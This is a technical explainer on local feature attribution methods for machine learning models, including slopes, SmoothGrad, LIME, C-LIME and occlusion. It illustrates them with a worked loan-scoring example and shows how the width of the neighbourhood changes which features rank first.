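# Identifying the features that matter most to a model's output near a given input

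## What it means for a feature to matter near an input

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine learning model. The model computes its output from a list of features. For example, a bank's model computes a score from an applicant's income, savings and debt, and a hospital's model computes a probability of disease from the pixels of an X-ray. An attribution method scores each feature by how much it mattered to the prediction. A model may take thousands of features, so people are usually interested in the few with the highest scores.

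A feature can matter in several reasonable senses, and the top-ranked features can differ between them even for the same model and input. In the local sense, a feature matters if the output changes when the feature varies within a stated range around its actual value.

### Models, attributions and neighbourhoods

The model is a function f that takes d features, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns one number, f(x). A feature is any component of the input that can vary separately, such as a table column, a pixel, a word or a passage of text. If the model has several outputs, f(x) is the one to be explained, such as the score of one class. If the output leads to a yes-or-no decision, as in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), the decision depends on whether f(x) reaches a threshold t. An attribution is a list of d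 numbers that a method computes from f and x, and sometimes from a baseline, which is a reference input (or a distribution of inputs) to compare x with.

"Near x" needs a definition too. The simplest neighbourhood is a ball, meaning every input within distance r of x. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a one-feature version, in which feature j ranges from x_j − δ to x_j + δ while the other features stay fixed. A neighbourhood can also be defined by a probability distribution, which can give inputs close to x more weight than distant ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists this distribution among the five choices that define an attribution method.

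The neighbourhood can also be a region whose shape depends on the model. Günther and colleagues give an example with a decision tree trained on German credit data. From their explanation, a rejected applicant learns that the tree also rejects similar people, for the same reason, if they are younger than 26.5, have no checking account and have less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings.

Which features matter can depend on the size of the neighbourhood. A decision tree's output is constant between its split points, so in a small enough ball around almost any input, the output doesn't change and no feature matters. If the ball is wide enough to cross a split, at least one feature matters.

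### Three questions about one loan

Take an invented bank whose model uses three features, all in thousands of dollars:

f = min(income, 40 + 2 × savings − 0.5 × debt)

The first term caps the score at the applicant's income, and the second increases with savings and decreases with debt. The bank lends to applicants who score 50 or more.

| | Income | Savings | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
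| The applicant | 40 | 6 | 32 | 36 (refused) |
| Someone who narrowly passed | 60 | 9 | 8 | 54 (approved) |

One way to rank the features is by how much the score can change when each one moves. If each figure can move by up to $1,000 either way, savings can shift the score by 2 points and debt by half a point. Income cannot shift it at all, because it caps the score at 40 and the score is only 36. Savings therefore has the greatest local importance. At a radius of $5,000, income can also change the score, since an income of 35 would lower it to 35. An extra $5,000 of savings would add only 4 points instead of 10 because of the cap.

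*Which feature accounts for the score, compared with a baseline?* If the baseline is the narrow pass, the applicant scores 18 points below it. When all three figures change together in a straight line from the baseline to hers, the cap never takes effect, and debt accounts for 12 of the points and savings for 6. Debt contributes the most even though a dollar of debt changes her score only a quarter as much as a dollar of savings. The Shapley rule from game theory, on which the popular method SHAP is based, divides the 18 points differently. It switches the features from their baseline values to hers one at a time and averages each feature's contribution over every order. This attributes 6.3 points to income, but debt still contributes the most, at 7.3.

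Fixing income alone is enough to keep the decision the same. At an income of 40, the score cannot pass 40, whatever happens to savings and debt. Fixing income therefore guarantees the refusal, even though income is the only feature with no local importance at $1,000. Fixing both savings and debt also guarantees the refusal, because together they limit the score to 36 at any income, but fixing only one of them does not.

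The applicant would need all of this to plan sensibly. More savings would raise her score a little, but changing any single feature would not get her the loan.

Credit law deals with the first two questions separately. American lenders must state the principal reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of that rule, lets them choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for people at or slightly above the pass mark or for all applicants. Both methods measure contributions relative to a baseline. In a European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, it could be appropriate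 to tell such a person to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is close to the local question, but it concerns the decision rather than the score.

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) find that listing what counted against someone serves a fundamentally different goal from listing changes that would have altered the decision. The first justifies the decision, while the second gives the person advice. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020), for example, SHAP ranked the loan amount first for all four of the refused loans studied, but this didn't tell the first applicant what would have to be different.

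A high rank also doesn't guarantee that a feature is sufficient for the output. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) tested the top three features according to SHAP and to LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around the input. The researchers first changed only one of those features and looked for a different decision. They then fixed that feature and let a search change all the others. Often, changing a highly ranked feature did not flip the decision, and fixing it did not preserve the decision. Neither method defines its scores by these tests, so the results don't necessarily show an error in the scores, but they are a good reason not to conclude from a top rank that the feature decided the output.

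### Two words with too many meanings

The literature uses "local" in two unrelated contrasts. In one, Ancona et al. (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call an attribution local if it describes how the output changes under infinitesimally small perturbations of the input, and global if it describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline. Their example is a linear model of someone's capital in ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The second investment matters more locally, because each dollar in it returns about ten times as much. But if the investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for only $10,000. The first therefore matters more globally, even though the model is linear. Srinivas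 and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, use the same terms and report that in practical networks the two notions almost always identify entirely different features as important.

More often, "local" describes an explanation of one prediction and "global" an explanation of the whole model. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) defines the words this way. SHAP is local by this definition, although it is global in Ancona's sense. *VARSHAP* (2025) uses both senses. It classes methods as local when they explain an individual prediction, then faults SHAP for missing local behaviour because of its "global dependence". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) handles this better by treating the size of the perturbation and the scope of the explanation as separate axes.

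From here on, "local" refers to the neighbourhood around the input. A feature's local importance is how the output responds when the feature changes within that neighbourhood. This report uses "contribution" for what Ancona and colleagues call a "global attribution".

"Sensitivity" is worse, with four meanings in circulation.

- It can mean the response of the output. Sensitivity analysis, a long-established field in engineering and economics, studies how a model's inputs influence its output, and *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* (2023) argues that interpreting a machine learning model is a form of it. The term for this below is local importance.
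- It can name an axiom, a rule about when a feature must, or must not, receive a non-zero score. In the version of Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, a feature that never affects the output anywhere must score zero at every input. Other axioms with the same name demand different things, so the word appears below only with its version attached.
- It can mean the instability of the explanation itself, as in the title *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). The opposite property, an attribution that barely moves when the input or model changes slightly, is stability.
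- In statistics it is the chance that a test detects something that is present. Bilodeau and colleagues use it so, with a footnote to warn readers about the previous meaning. The term below is true positive rate.

A careless reader could mistake a result about one of these for a result about another. High sensitivity is usually bad in an explanation, though it is good in a test.

### Piecewise-linear models

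Much of the theory of local importance concerns models made of flat pieces. A function is piecewise linear if its input space splits into regions and, on each region i, the function has the form

f(x) = w_i · x + b_i

with its own list of weights w_i and its own constant b_i, the bias. (Mathematicians say "affine" when the bias is not zero.) The loan model has two regions. Where the cap does not bind, the weights on income, savings and debt are (0, 2, −0.5) and the bias is 40. Where it does, they are (1, 0, 0) and the bias is 0. Inside a region the weights describe the response exactly: twice the change gives twice the effect, right up to the border. At the border they jump.

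Many neural networks belong to this class because of their hidden units. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, takes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, z, and outputs max(0, z). It is therefore either off, with output zero, or on, in which case it passes z along unchanged. A network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = W₂ max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where the W's are matrices of weights and the b's are biases. Now look only at inputs that switch on the same units. Let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. For all those inputs,

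f(x) = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂)

The first bracket holds the weights of the region and the second its bias. The same step applies to each further layer, since a linear function of a linear function is linear. Once the states of the earlier layers are fixed, a unit is on when a linear inequality in x holds. The inputs that share an on/off pattern therefore fill a convex region with flat sides, as *REALM* (2026) explains. A network with n hidden units has at most 2ⁿ patterns, which is often too many to be useful. *REALM* merges the regions into a few larger ones on which the network is approximately linear.

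The loan model is a small ReLU network. One unit passes income on unchanged, which works because income is never negative. A second unit computes max(0, income − 40 − 2 × savings + 0.5 × debt), and the output is the first unit minus the second. For the applicant, the second unit is on with value 4, so the output is her income of 40 minus 4, or 36.

Conversely, ReLU networks can represent any continuous piecewise-linear function, as *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) shows. One can therefore design such a function to behave one way near x and differently farther away, and some ReLU network will compute it. Bilodeau and colleagues build their counterexamples this way. Srinivas and Fleuret start from the simpler fact that a linear piece has d + 1 parameters (d weights and a bias), while an attribution has only d numbers.

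Networks with smooth units such as the sigmoid have no regions where they are exactly linear. The transformers behind current language models also lack such regions, because their attention layers multiply computed quantities together. For these models, a linear description near x is only an approximation, and its accuracy depends on the neighbourhood.

### Who asks the local question

Auditors ask whether a feature matters near an input to find spurious features, which the model ought to ignore. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a watermark on an X-ray. The auditor wants to know whether changing only the watermark's pixels on this scan would change the predicted probability of disease.

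Applicants and patients have a different reason. Günther and colleagues mention a loan applicant who wonders whether earning more would be enough, and a doctor who wants to know how a change in blood pressure would alter a predicted outcome. For this kind of advice, known as recourse, the neighbourhood has to cover the changes a person could realistically make. This is difficult because real changes rarely affect only one feature, although it is easy to vary a single feature on a computer. Barocas and colleagues point out that someone who takes a better-paid job raises their income but also resets their length of employment, which may worsen the model's prediction for them.

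Developers use local importance in debugging to check whether a model responds sensibly to its inputs. Usually nobody knows the right response. Higgs and colleagues therefore trained a ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system of three equations from which they could compute the true responses. The network explained 99.99% of the variance in held-out data. Yet its responses could differ most from the physical ones where its forecasts were best, so a developer who looked only at forecast error would have missed the problem.

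## Scoring features by a slope or a local linear fit

Close to a given input, a smooth model behaves almost like a linear one. The first-order Taylor expansion makes this precise. If each feature j moves by a small amount Δ_j, then

f(x + Δ) ≈ f(x) + (∂f/∂x₁)Δ₁ + … + (∂f/∂x_d)Δ_d

The partial derivative ∂f/∂x_j is the slope of the output in feature j at x while the other features stay fixed. The d slopes together form the gradient, ∇f(x). The error of the linear approximation they give shrinks faster than the changes in the features, so the slopes fully describe the model's response to infinitesimal changes. In a piecewise-linear model, the slopes are the weights of the region around x. For the loan applicant, they are 0 for income, 2 for savings and −0.5 for debt. The slope for savings stays at 2 until she has added $2,000, when the cap applies.

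### Slopes, shares and units

The simplest ranking orders the features by the size of their slopes. Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, square the slopes and convert them into percentages:

share of feature j = 100 × (∂f/∂x_j)² / Σ_k (∂f/∂x_k)²

For the applicant, savings gets a 94% share and debt gets 6%. Squaring the slopes keeps the features in the same order but widens the gaps between them. The slope for savings is four times the slope for debt, so its share is sixteen times as large.

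Slopes are quick to compute, because a single backward pass through a neural network gives all of them. Horel and colleagues trained a network to predict credit card defaults from 23 features, then ranked the features over the whole training set of 25,000 customers. Ranking by slope took half a second, compared with six hours for LIME, and four features appeared in both top fives. They averaged the squared slopes over all customers and counted how often LIME picked each feature, so the result doesn't show whether the methods agree about any one customer.

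A slope also depends on the units of its feature. Suppose the bank starts to record savings in hundreds of dollars but still records debt in thousands. The slope for savings falls from 2 to 0.2 and the slope for debt stays at −0.5, so debt now leads with 86% of the total, even though the model and the applicant haven't changed.

To repair this, multiply each slope by the distance δ_j that the feature may move:

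local importance of feature j = |∂f/∂x_j| × δ_j

The units now cancel, so if both figures may move by $1,000, savings leads again whatever units the bank uses. Within one linear region, the product is exactly the most that feature j can change the output on its own. The ranking now depends on δ, as it should. If debt could move by $5,000 and savings by only $1,000, debt would lead by 2.5 points to 2. Rescaling all features to a common range before training and then comparing raw slopes also implies a choice of δ, in which each feature may move by its full range in the data.

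### Multiplying by the input, and removing it

Gradient × Input multiplies each slope by the feature's own value:

score of feature j = x_j × ∂f/∂x_j

These scores are the terms in a first-order Taylor estimate of the difference between f(x) and the output at an all-zero input, which assumes that the slopes at x hold all the way to zero. The applicant's scores are 0 for income, 12 for savings and −16 for debt, so debt now ranks first. As Sarpong and Commey note, the scores add up to the true difference only if the model is linear. Here they add up to −4, but the true difference is 36, because the model outputs 36 for this applicant and would output 0 for an applicant with zeros everywhere.

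Changing the unit from thousands to hundreds of dollars doesn't affect these scores, but moving the zero point does. If the bank recorded debt as the excess over $30,000, the score for debt would shrink from −16 to −1. In images the zero point is usually black, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that Gradient × Input can then never highlight a black ball on a white background. They also observe that multiplying by the input makes the maps look sharper, and that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself. They still accept the product as a sensible measure of a feature's contribution to the total, since in a linear model w_j x_j is what feature j adds to the output.

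Occlusion replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, with a reference value and records how far the output falls, without using slopes. If the reference is zero, removing the applicant's savings lowers her score by 12 points. Removing her debt raises it by only 4, because the score is capped at 40. Removing her income lowers it by all 36 points, so income ranks first, although changing her income by $1,000 would not change the score. Occlusion measures the effect of a large change to one feature at a time, and it is less local the farther the reference is from x.

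### LIME

LIME also removes features, but it removes many at a time and then fits a linear model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) to work with any model that accepts queries, including models with no useful gradient.

1. Describe the input by a list of parts, each present or absent. For a text the parts are words. For an image they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
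2. Create altered copies of the input by removing random selections of parts. In an image, LIME greys out the missing patches.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy z a weight for its closeness to x, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear function g of the present/absent list z′ that minimises the weighted squared error, Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))², usually after choosing a short list of parts to keep.
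6. Read off the coefficients of g. These are the scores.

The loan model has only three features and therefore eight on/off combinations, so sampling is unnecessary. Removing a feature sets it to zero and halves the combination's weight. The four combinations without income all score 0. With income present, the scores are 36 with all three features, 24 without savings, 40 without debt and 40 with income alone. The best weighted linear fit with a constant term has coefficients of 34.7 for income, 5.3 for savings and −5.3 for debt.

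Ribeiro and colleagues used such a list to show that a classifier had learned from message headers. They had trained it to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. For one post, LIME's top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

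They also described two cases where a linear fit on parts must fail. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", the presence or absence of patches cannot explain the label. If the model is strongly non-linear even near x, no linear g will match it, though the user can detect this from the fit's error on the altered copies.

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traces a further weakness of the original design to steps 2 and 4. If each patch is equally likely to be kept or removed, most copies lose about half their patches. With 20 patches and LIME's default width for images, σ = 0.25, such a copy has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a copy that lacks one patch has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and only about 2 copies in 100,000 lack one patch or none. The data therefore have almost no influence on the fit, and the penalty that LIME's software puts on large coefficients pulls them all towards zero.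 On 100 ImageNet photographs, the top 20 patches from different random seeds had an average overlap of about 0.4 (where 1 means identical lists), even with more than 2,000 copies. The linear model explained almost none of the variation in the output.

Their remedy is to draw samples close to the input and weight them all equally. They report stable results with 200 to 400 samples, but that stability may mean little for the variant that still removes whole patches. Under its formula, at the default width, each patch has about a one in ten million chance of being removed from a sample. A few hundred samples would then nearly all be the original image, and a fit to copies of one image can be stable without revealing anything. Their other variant, which adds Gaussian noise to the input, doesn't have this problem.

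### SmoothGrad and C-LIME

Maps of raw gradients for image classifiers look speckled, with high scores on pixels that seem random to a person. Smilkov and colleagues suggested that this happens because the slopes fluctuate. They gradually changed a photograph into a slightly noisy copy that looked identical, and plotted the slope of the class score with respect to one pixel. The slope varied widely, even though the classification stayed correct throughout. This is expected of a ReLU network, since its slopes jump at every border between linear regions.

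SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

score = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + ξ_i), with each ξ_i drawn from a Gaussian of standard deviation σ

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values usually worked best, and that using more than 50 copies changed little. They judged the maps by eye because they had no correct map to compare them with, so their evidence shows that the maps look cleaner, not that they are more accurate.

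On a piecewise-linear model, SmoothGrad gives each region's weights a share equal to the chance that a noisy copy lands there. With noise of $1,000 on each of the applicant's figures, the cap binds in about 4% of copies, and the three slopes become 0.04, 1.92 and −0.48. The five sets of scores so far disagree about which feature comes first:

| Method | Income | Savings | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
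| Slope (points per $1,000) | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of $1,000 (points per $1,000) | 0.04 | 1.92 | −0.48 |
| Gradient × Input (points) | 0 | 12 | −16 |
| Occlusion, zero for absent (points) | 36 | 12 | −4 |
| LIME, zero for absent (points) | 34.7 | 5.3 | −5.3 |

Gaussian noise can also produce impossible inputs. With noise of $5,000, about one copy in nine would give the applicant negative savings. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad's maps to samples outside the valid range and adapts the noise to avoid them.

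A linear fit can reach the same scores without using any gradients. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, defined a variant of LIME for continuous features, C-LIME. It draws Gaussian noise around x, as SmoothGrad does, and fits an ordinary linear regression to the outputs, with no closeness weights and no penalty on the coefficients. They proved that with unlimited samples the two methods agree, and that both give

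score of feature j = cov(a_j, f(a)) / σ²

where a is a noisy copy of x. A feature scores highly, in other words, if the output tends to rise and fall with it.

The proof uses Stein's lemma, which requires a function without jumps, so it covers ReLU networks but not decision trees. A tree's output is flat almost everywhere, so SmoothGrad would average gradients of zero, while C-LIME's regression would still detect the steps between leaves. The regression is therefore the better choice for models with jumps.

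When a gradient is available, SmoothGrad needs fewer samples than C-LIME. In Agarwal and colleagues' bounds, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, and slightly faster than the number of features for C-LIME. Their experiments needed far fewer samples than the bounds require, but SmoothGrad still converged sooner. They also proved that both methods are stable. The scores at two nearby inputs differ by at most the distance between the inputs times M/(2σ), where M is the model's steepest gradient anywhere, so the bound tightens as the noise σ grows.

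### One framework for eight methods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extended this kind of result to eight methods. They treat an attribution as the answer to an approximation problem. Choose a class G of simple models, a distribution Z of noise ξ that defines the neighbourhood, and a loss ℓ that measures how badly a simple model g imitates f. The explanation is the g that minimises the expected loss:

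g* = argmin over g in G of E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z

They require the loss to be zero exactly when f and g agree on every perturbed input. In all eight methods, g is linear and its weights are the scores. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. In the table, ⊙ means feature-by-feature multiplication.

| Method | Perturbed inputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x + ξ, with Gaussian ξ of width σ | squared error |
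| SmoothGrad | x + ξ, with Gaussian ξ of width σ | gradient matching |
| Plain gradient | x + ξ, with Gaussian ξ and σ → 0 | gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | ξx, with one number ξ uniform between 0 and 1 | gradient matching |
| Gradient × Input | ξx, with ξ uniform between a and 1, and a → 1 | gradient matching |
| LIME | x ⊙ ξ, with on/off ξ drawn by an exponential kernel | squared error |
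| KernelSHAP | x ⊙ ξ, with on/off ξ drawn by the Shapley kernel | squared error |
| Occlusion | x ⊙ ξ, with a single random feature of ξ on | squared error |

Integrated Gradients averages slopes along a line from a baseline to x, and KernelSHAP estimates SHAP scores by regression. Occlusion fits the table a little awkwardly because its linear model approximates the drop in output when the chosen feature is removed, not the output at the perturbed input.

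The gradient-matching loss compares slopes instead of outputs:

ℓ = ‖∇f(x + ξ) − ∇g(x + ξ)‖²

Two functions with the same slopes everywhere can differ only by a constant, so this loss determines g up to a constant. For SmoothGrad, g(x) = w · x and its gradient is w at every point. The expected loss is therefore

L(w) = E‖∇f(x + ξ) − w‖²

To find the minimum, differentiate with respect to w and set the result to zero:

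−2 E[∇f(x + ξ) − w] = 0, so w = E[∇f(x + ξ)]

The right-hand side is the limit of SmoothGrad's average as the number of samples grows. This holds because the mean is the point with the smallest average squared distance to a set of points. The same steps work for a finite number of samples, with a sum in place of the expectation, so the two agree exactly when they use the same noisy copies.

As σ shrinks, the noisy copies get closer to x. If the gradient is continuous there, its average over the copies approaches the plain gradient ∇f(x). In the loan model, the SmoothGrad score for savings is 1.27 with noise of $5,000 and 1.92 with noise of $1,000, and it approaches the plain slope of 2 as the noise goes to zero.

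The squared-error loss also gives SmoothGrad, a result Agarwal and colleagues derived by a different route. Minimising E[(f(x + ξ) − w · ξ)²] gives E[f(x + ξ)ξ] = σ²w, and by Stein's lemma the left-hand side equals σ² E[∇f(x + ξ)]. Dividing by σ² gives w = E[∇f(x + ξ)], which is SmoothGrad.

### The model recovery test

The eight methods share one form but still give different scores, so Han and colleagues proposed a test for choosing among them. When the model f is simple enough to belong to G, a method passes if, for some setting of its noise, the best approximation g* is f itself.

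For a linear model f(x) = w · x, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME all return w, so they pass the test. LIME perturbs the input only by switching features on or off. With ξ_j as the switch for feature j, the model's output is Σ w_j x_j ξ_j, so LIME's coefficient on that switch is w_j x_j. KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input return the same products, so all five methods fail the test.

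According to Han and colleagues, these five methods fail to recover w because their loss gives g the noise ξ as input but gives f the perturbed input. If g also took the perturbed input, the methods would recover w, but Integrated Gradients would lose its multiplication by the input and Gradient × Input would become the plain gradient. On/off noise would still be unreliable for continuous features. For example, suppose f(x) = sin(wx) and wx = π. On/off noise can produce only the inputs 0 and x, and the output is zero at both, so the model looks constant.

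They drew these recommendations from the test:

- For continuous features, use the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or C-LIME, or the corrected versions of Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input.
- For binary features, use LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion. Slopes have no meaning there, and the on/off noise covers every possible input.
- For discrete features with more than two values, use none of the eight. Design a new method with a suitable discrete noise.

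This is sound advice for anyone who wants local importance, but the test is biased toward methods that measure it, because the test's correct answer for a linear model is w, which is the local importance. On the two-investment model of Ancona and colleagues, the methods that pass give what another dollar in each investment would yield, while those that fail give what each investment contributed to the total. A user who wanted contributions would have no reason to reject a method for failing.

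Passing the test also guarantees little, because it concerns only models that are already simple. No linear g can equal a non-linear f over all inputs. Han and colleagues proved a "no free lunch" theorem to this effect: any explanation fits badly in some neighbourhood.

### The 2022 experiments

Han and colleagues ran three experiments on two tables of data. The first, from the World Health Organization, has 2,938 observations of countries, each with 20 features, and the models predicted life expectancy. The second has 9,871 applications for home equity credit, each with 24 features, and the models predicted whether the applicant would avoid falling 90 days behind on payments. For each table, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, which had three, five and eight hidden layers of eight units each. They explained predictions for 100 random test points.

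They first tested the theory by computing scores for seven of the methods (all but C-LIME) in two ways: with Captum, Meta's library of attribution methods, and by numerically minimising the loss in the framework. Methods that sample used 1,000 perturbations. For a three-layer network on the life expectancy data, each method's Captum scores were closest to its own scores from the framework. The methods also formed two clusters with similar scores, one containing SmoothGrad and the plain gradient and the other containing the five methods that multiply by the input.

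In the second experiment the model was a linear regression, so the correct weights were known. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient recovered them, and the other five methods recovered the weights times the inputs. Since both results follow from proofs, the two experiments mainly confirm that the software implements the formulas correctly.

The third experiment tested whether the features with the lowest scores really matter little to the output. The researchers altered the k lowest-ranked features for each prediction and measured how much the output changed, with a smaller change counting as better. The five multiplying methods did best when the features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when Gaussian noise was added. Tests on the k highest-ranked features gave consistent results. Each cluster did best under the kind of change that its own neighbourhood contains,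 so a benchmark that deletes features will favour methods that also do so.

On the credit data, the networks reached 75% accuracy on test cases and the logistic regression reached 74%. The non-linear parts of the networks evidently added little, which made these models easy to explain. We therefore learn less from the experiments about models that a linear fit describes poorly.

### What the framework leaves out, and later work

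Several popular methods, including DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, replace the chain rule with their own rules as they pass scores back through a network. They don't fit the local-approximation view, because they can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Han and colleagues also exclude Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad, arguing that their scores can be independent of the model they are meant to explain.

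Methods that give unsigned scores can't pass the recovery test either, because a linear model with only positive weights can't reproduce one with a negative weight. This affects common practice, since Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet photographs. Sarpong and Commey add that averaging signed gradients gives the exact gradient of f blurred by the Gaussian noise. Taking absolute values before averaging doesn't give the gradient of any smoothed model.

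A year later, *GLIME* widened the framework, which Han and colleagues had used with raw features. Tan and colleagues let g use superpixels or other derived features, with any sampling distribution the user chooses. Their version covers LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad, the plain gradient, and two later variants of LIME that take their neighbourhoods from the training data or from a trained network.

A more basic criticism is that even an optimal fit may reveal nothing. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, imagine a user who knows what type of function the model is and has seen its prediction at x. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could predict on a random sample of other inputs. If the user knows that the model is linear, the gradient is as informative as possible, because the gradient and the prediction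 together determine the whole function.

Suppose the model is linear except for wiggles no higher than some small ε. The gradient at x then gives no information about predictions elsewhere, because the function can be bent in a tiny area around x to have any slope there without changing those predictions. The same is true if the user learns only which slope is largest, even when the function is smooth and has a known limit on its steepness. The gradient becomes informative if there is a limit on how fast the slopes can change, because the slope at x then constrains the slopes around it, and therefore the predictions.

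Averaging over a neighbourhood of fixed width makes a score harder to disturb in this way. By the covariance formula, wiggles no higher than ε can change a SmoothGrad or C-LIME score by at most about 0.8ε/σ, but they can set the plain gradient to any value.

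## Choosing the neighbourhood

The width of the neighbourhood can decide which feature ranks first. Take a model with two features,

f(x) = x₁³ + 0.15x₂

and the input where both are zero. The slope in x₁ is zero there, so the plain gradient ranks x₂ first. Now draw inputs uniformly from the square in which both features lie between −r and r, and fit a linear function to the outputs by least squares. The features vary independently around zero, so the fitted slope for x₁ is

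E[x₁ × x₁³] / E[x₁²] = (r⁴/5) / (r²/3) = 3r²/5

The slope for x₂ is 0.15 at every r.

| r | Slope for x₁ | Slope for x₂ | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.15 | x₂ |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | tie |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.15 | x₁ |

Both rankings are correct. The cube is almost flat near zero, but farther out it swamps the linear term.

The linear function explains at least 84% of the variation in the output at every r, so the quality of the fit does not show the change. The crossing point also depends on the measure of importance. If a feature's importance is the most it can change the output on its own, x₁ scores r³ and x₂ scores 0.15r, so x₁ becomes more important than x₂ at about r = 0.39 instead of 0.5.

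A wider neighbourhood usually makes the fit less accurate. In this example the typical error grows with r³. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020) derives a bound on a model's error on new data, and width affects two terms of the bound in opposite ways. One term measures how poorly the local fits match the model, and it tends to grow with width because each fit must extrapolate farther. The other grows as the neighbourhoods of different inputs overlap less, so narrower neighbourhoods tend to increase it.

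### The no free lunch theorem

The theorem of Han and colleagues depends on how far the model f is from the class G of simple models:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [max over all inputs x of the loss between f and g at x]

The quantity d(f, G) is the worst loss of the best simple model when it has to cover every possible input. If an explanation g* has a loss of at most ε throughout one neighbourhood of x, then by the theorem its loss reaches at least d(f, G) in another neighbourhood of x.

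To prove this, let x_adv be the input where g* has its largest loss, and let the second neighbourhood be the straight line from x to x_adv, sampled evenly. Since the line includes x_adv, the largest loss on it is the largest loss of g* over all inputs. That loss can't be smaller than d(f, G), the smallest worst-case loss that any member of G achieves, because g* belongs to G.

This example uses the cubic model with both features restricted to between −1 and 1 and the absolute error as the loss. The fit at r = 0.1 is off by at most 0.0004 in its own neighbourhood. The best linear function for the whole square has a slope of 0.75 in x₁ and is off by up to 0.25, so d(f, G) = 0.25. By the theorem, the narrow fit must be off by at least 0.25 somewhere in the square, and at x₁ = 1 it is off by 0.994.

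This doesn't show that a fit fails when the neighbourhood changes slightly. The line to x_adv may run to the far edge of the input space, where the model's behaviour is irrelevant to a local question. The guarantee also covers only the largest loss on the line, so the average loss could still be small.

A bad fit also doesn't imply a different ranking. If the model were x₁³ + 0.15x₂³, the theorem would still apply, but x₁ would rank first at every r. If f is itself in G, the distance is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile without specifying a neighbourhood. That seems right, although the cubic example supports it more directly than the theorem does.

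### One width for every feature

The simplest way to define the neighbourhood is with a single number, such as the noise level in SmoothGrad or the kernel width in LIME. The width is harder to choose in LIME's version for tables because it divides each feature's range into bins, by default the quartiles of the training data, and fits its linear model to whether each sample falls in the same bin as x for each feature.

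Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, tested how the neighbourhood's width affects the coefficients for the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that don't affect the model's output. At a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 for x₁, −4.1 for x₂ and zero for the rest. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ was also zero, but that of x₁ was not.

Their formula explains why. For a linear model, the coefficient equals the feature's slope times the difference between two weighted averages of that feature, one over samples inside the bin and one over samples outside it. The samples centre on the mean of the data, but the weights pull this centre towards x. As the width grows, the weighted centre moves back to the mean. If it passes the middle of the bin, the two averages are equal at that point and the coefficient is zero, however steep the slope.

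Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its value at x is 0.5. That value falls in the quartile from 0 to 0.67, and the feature's coefficient is zero at a width of about 0.69. A user could not tell from the output whether the model uses this feature, because a feature that the model ignores also gets a coefficient of zero.

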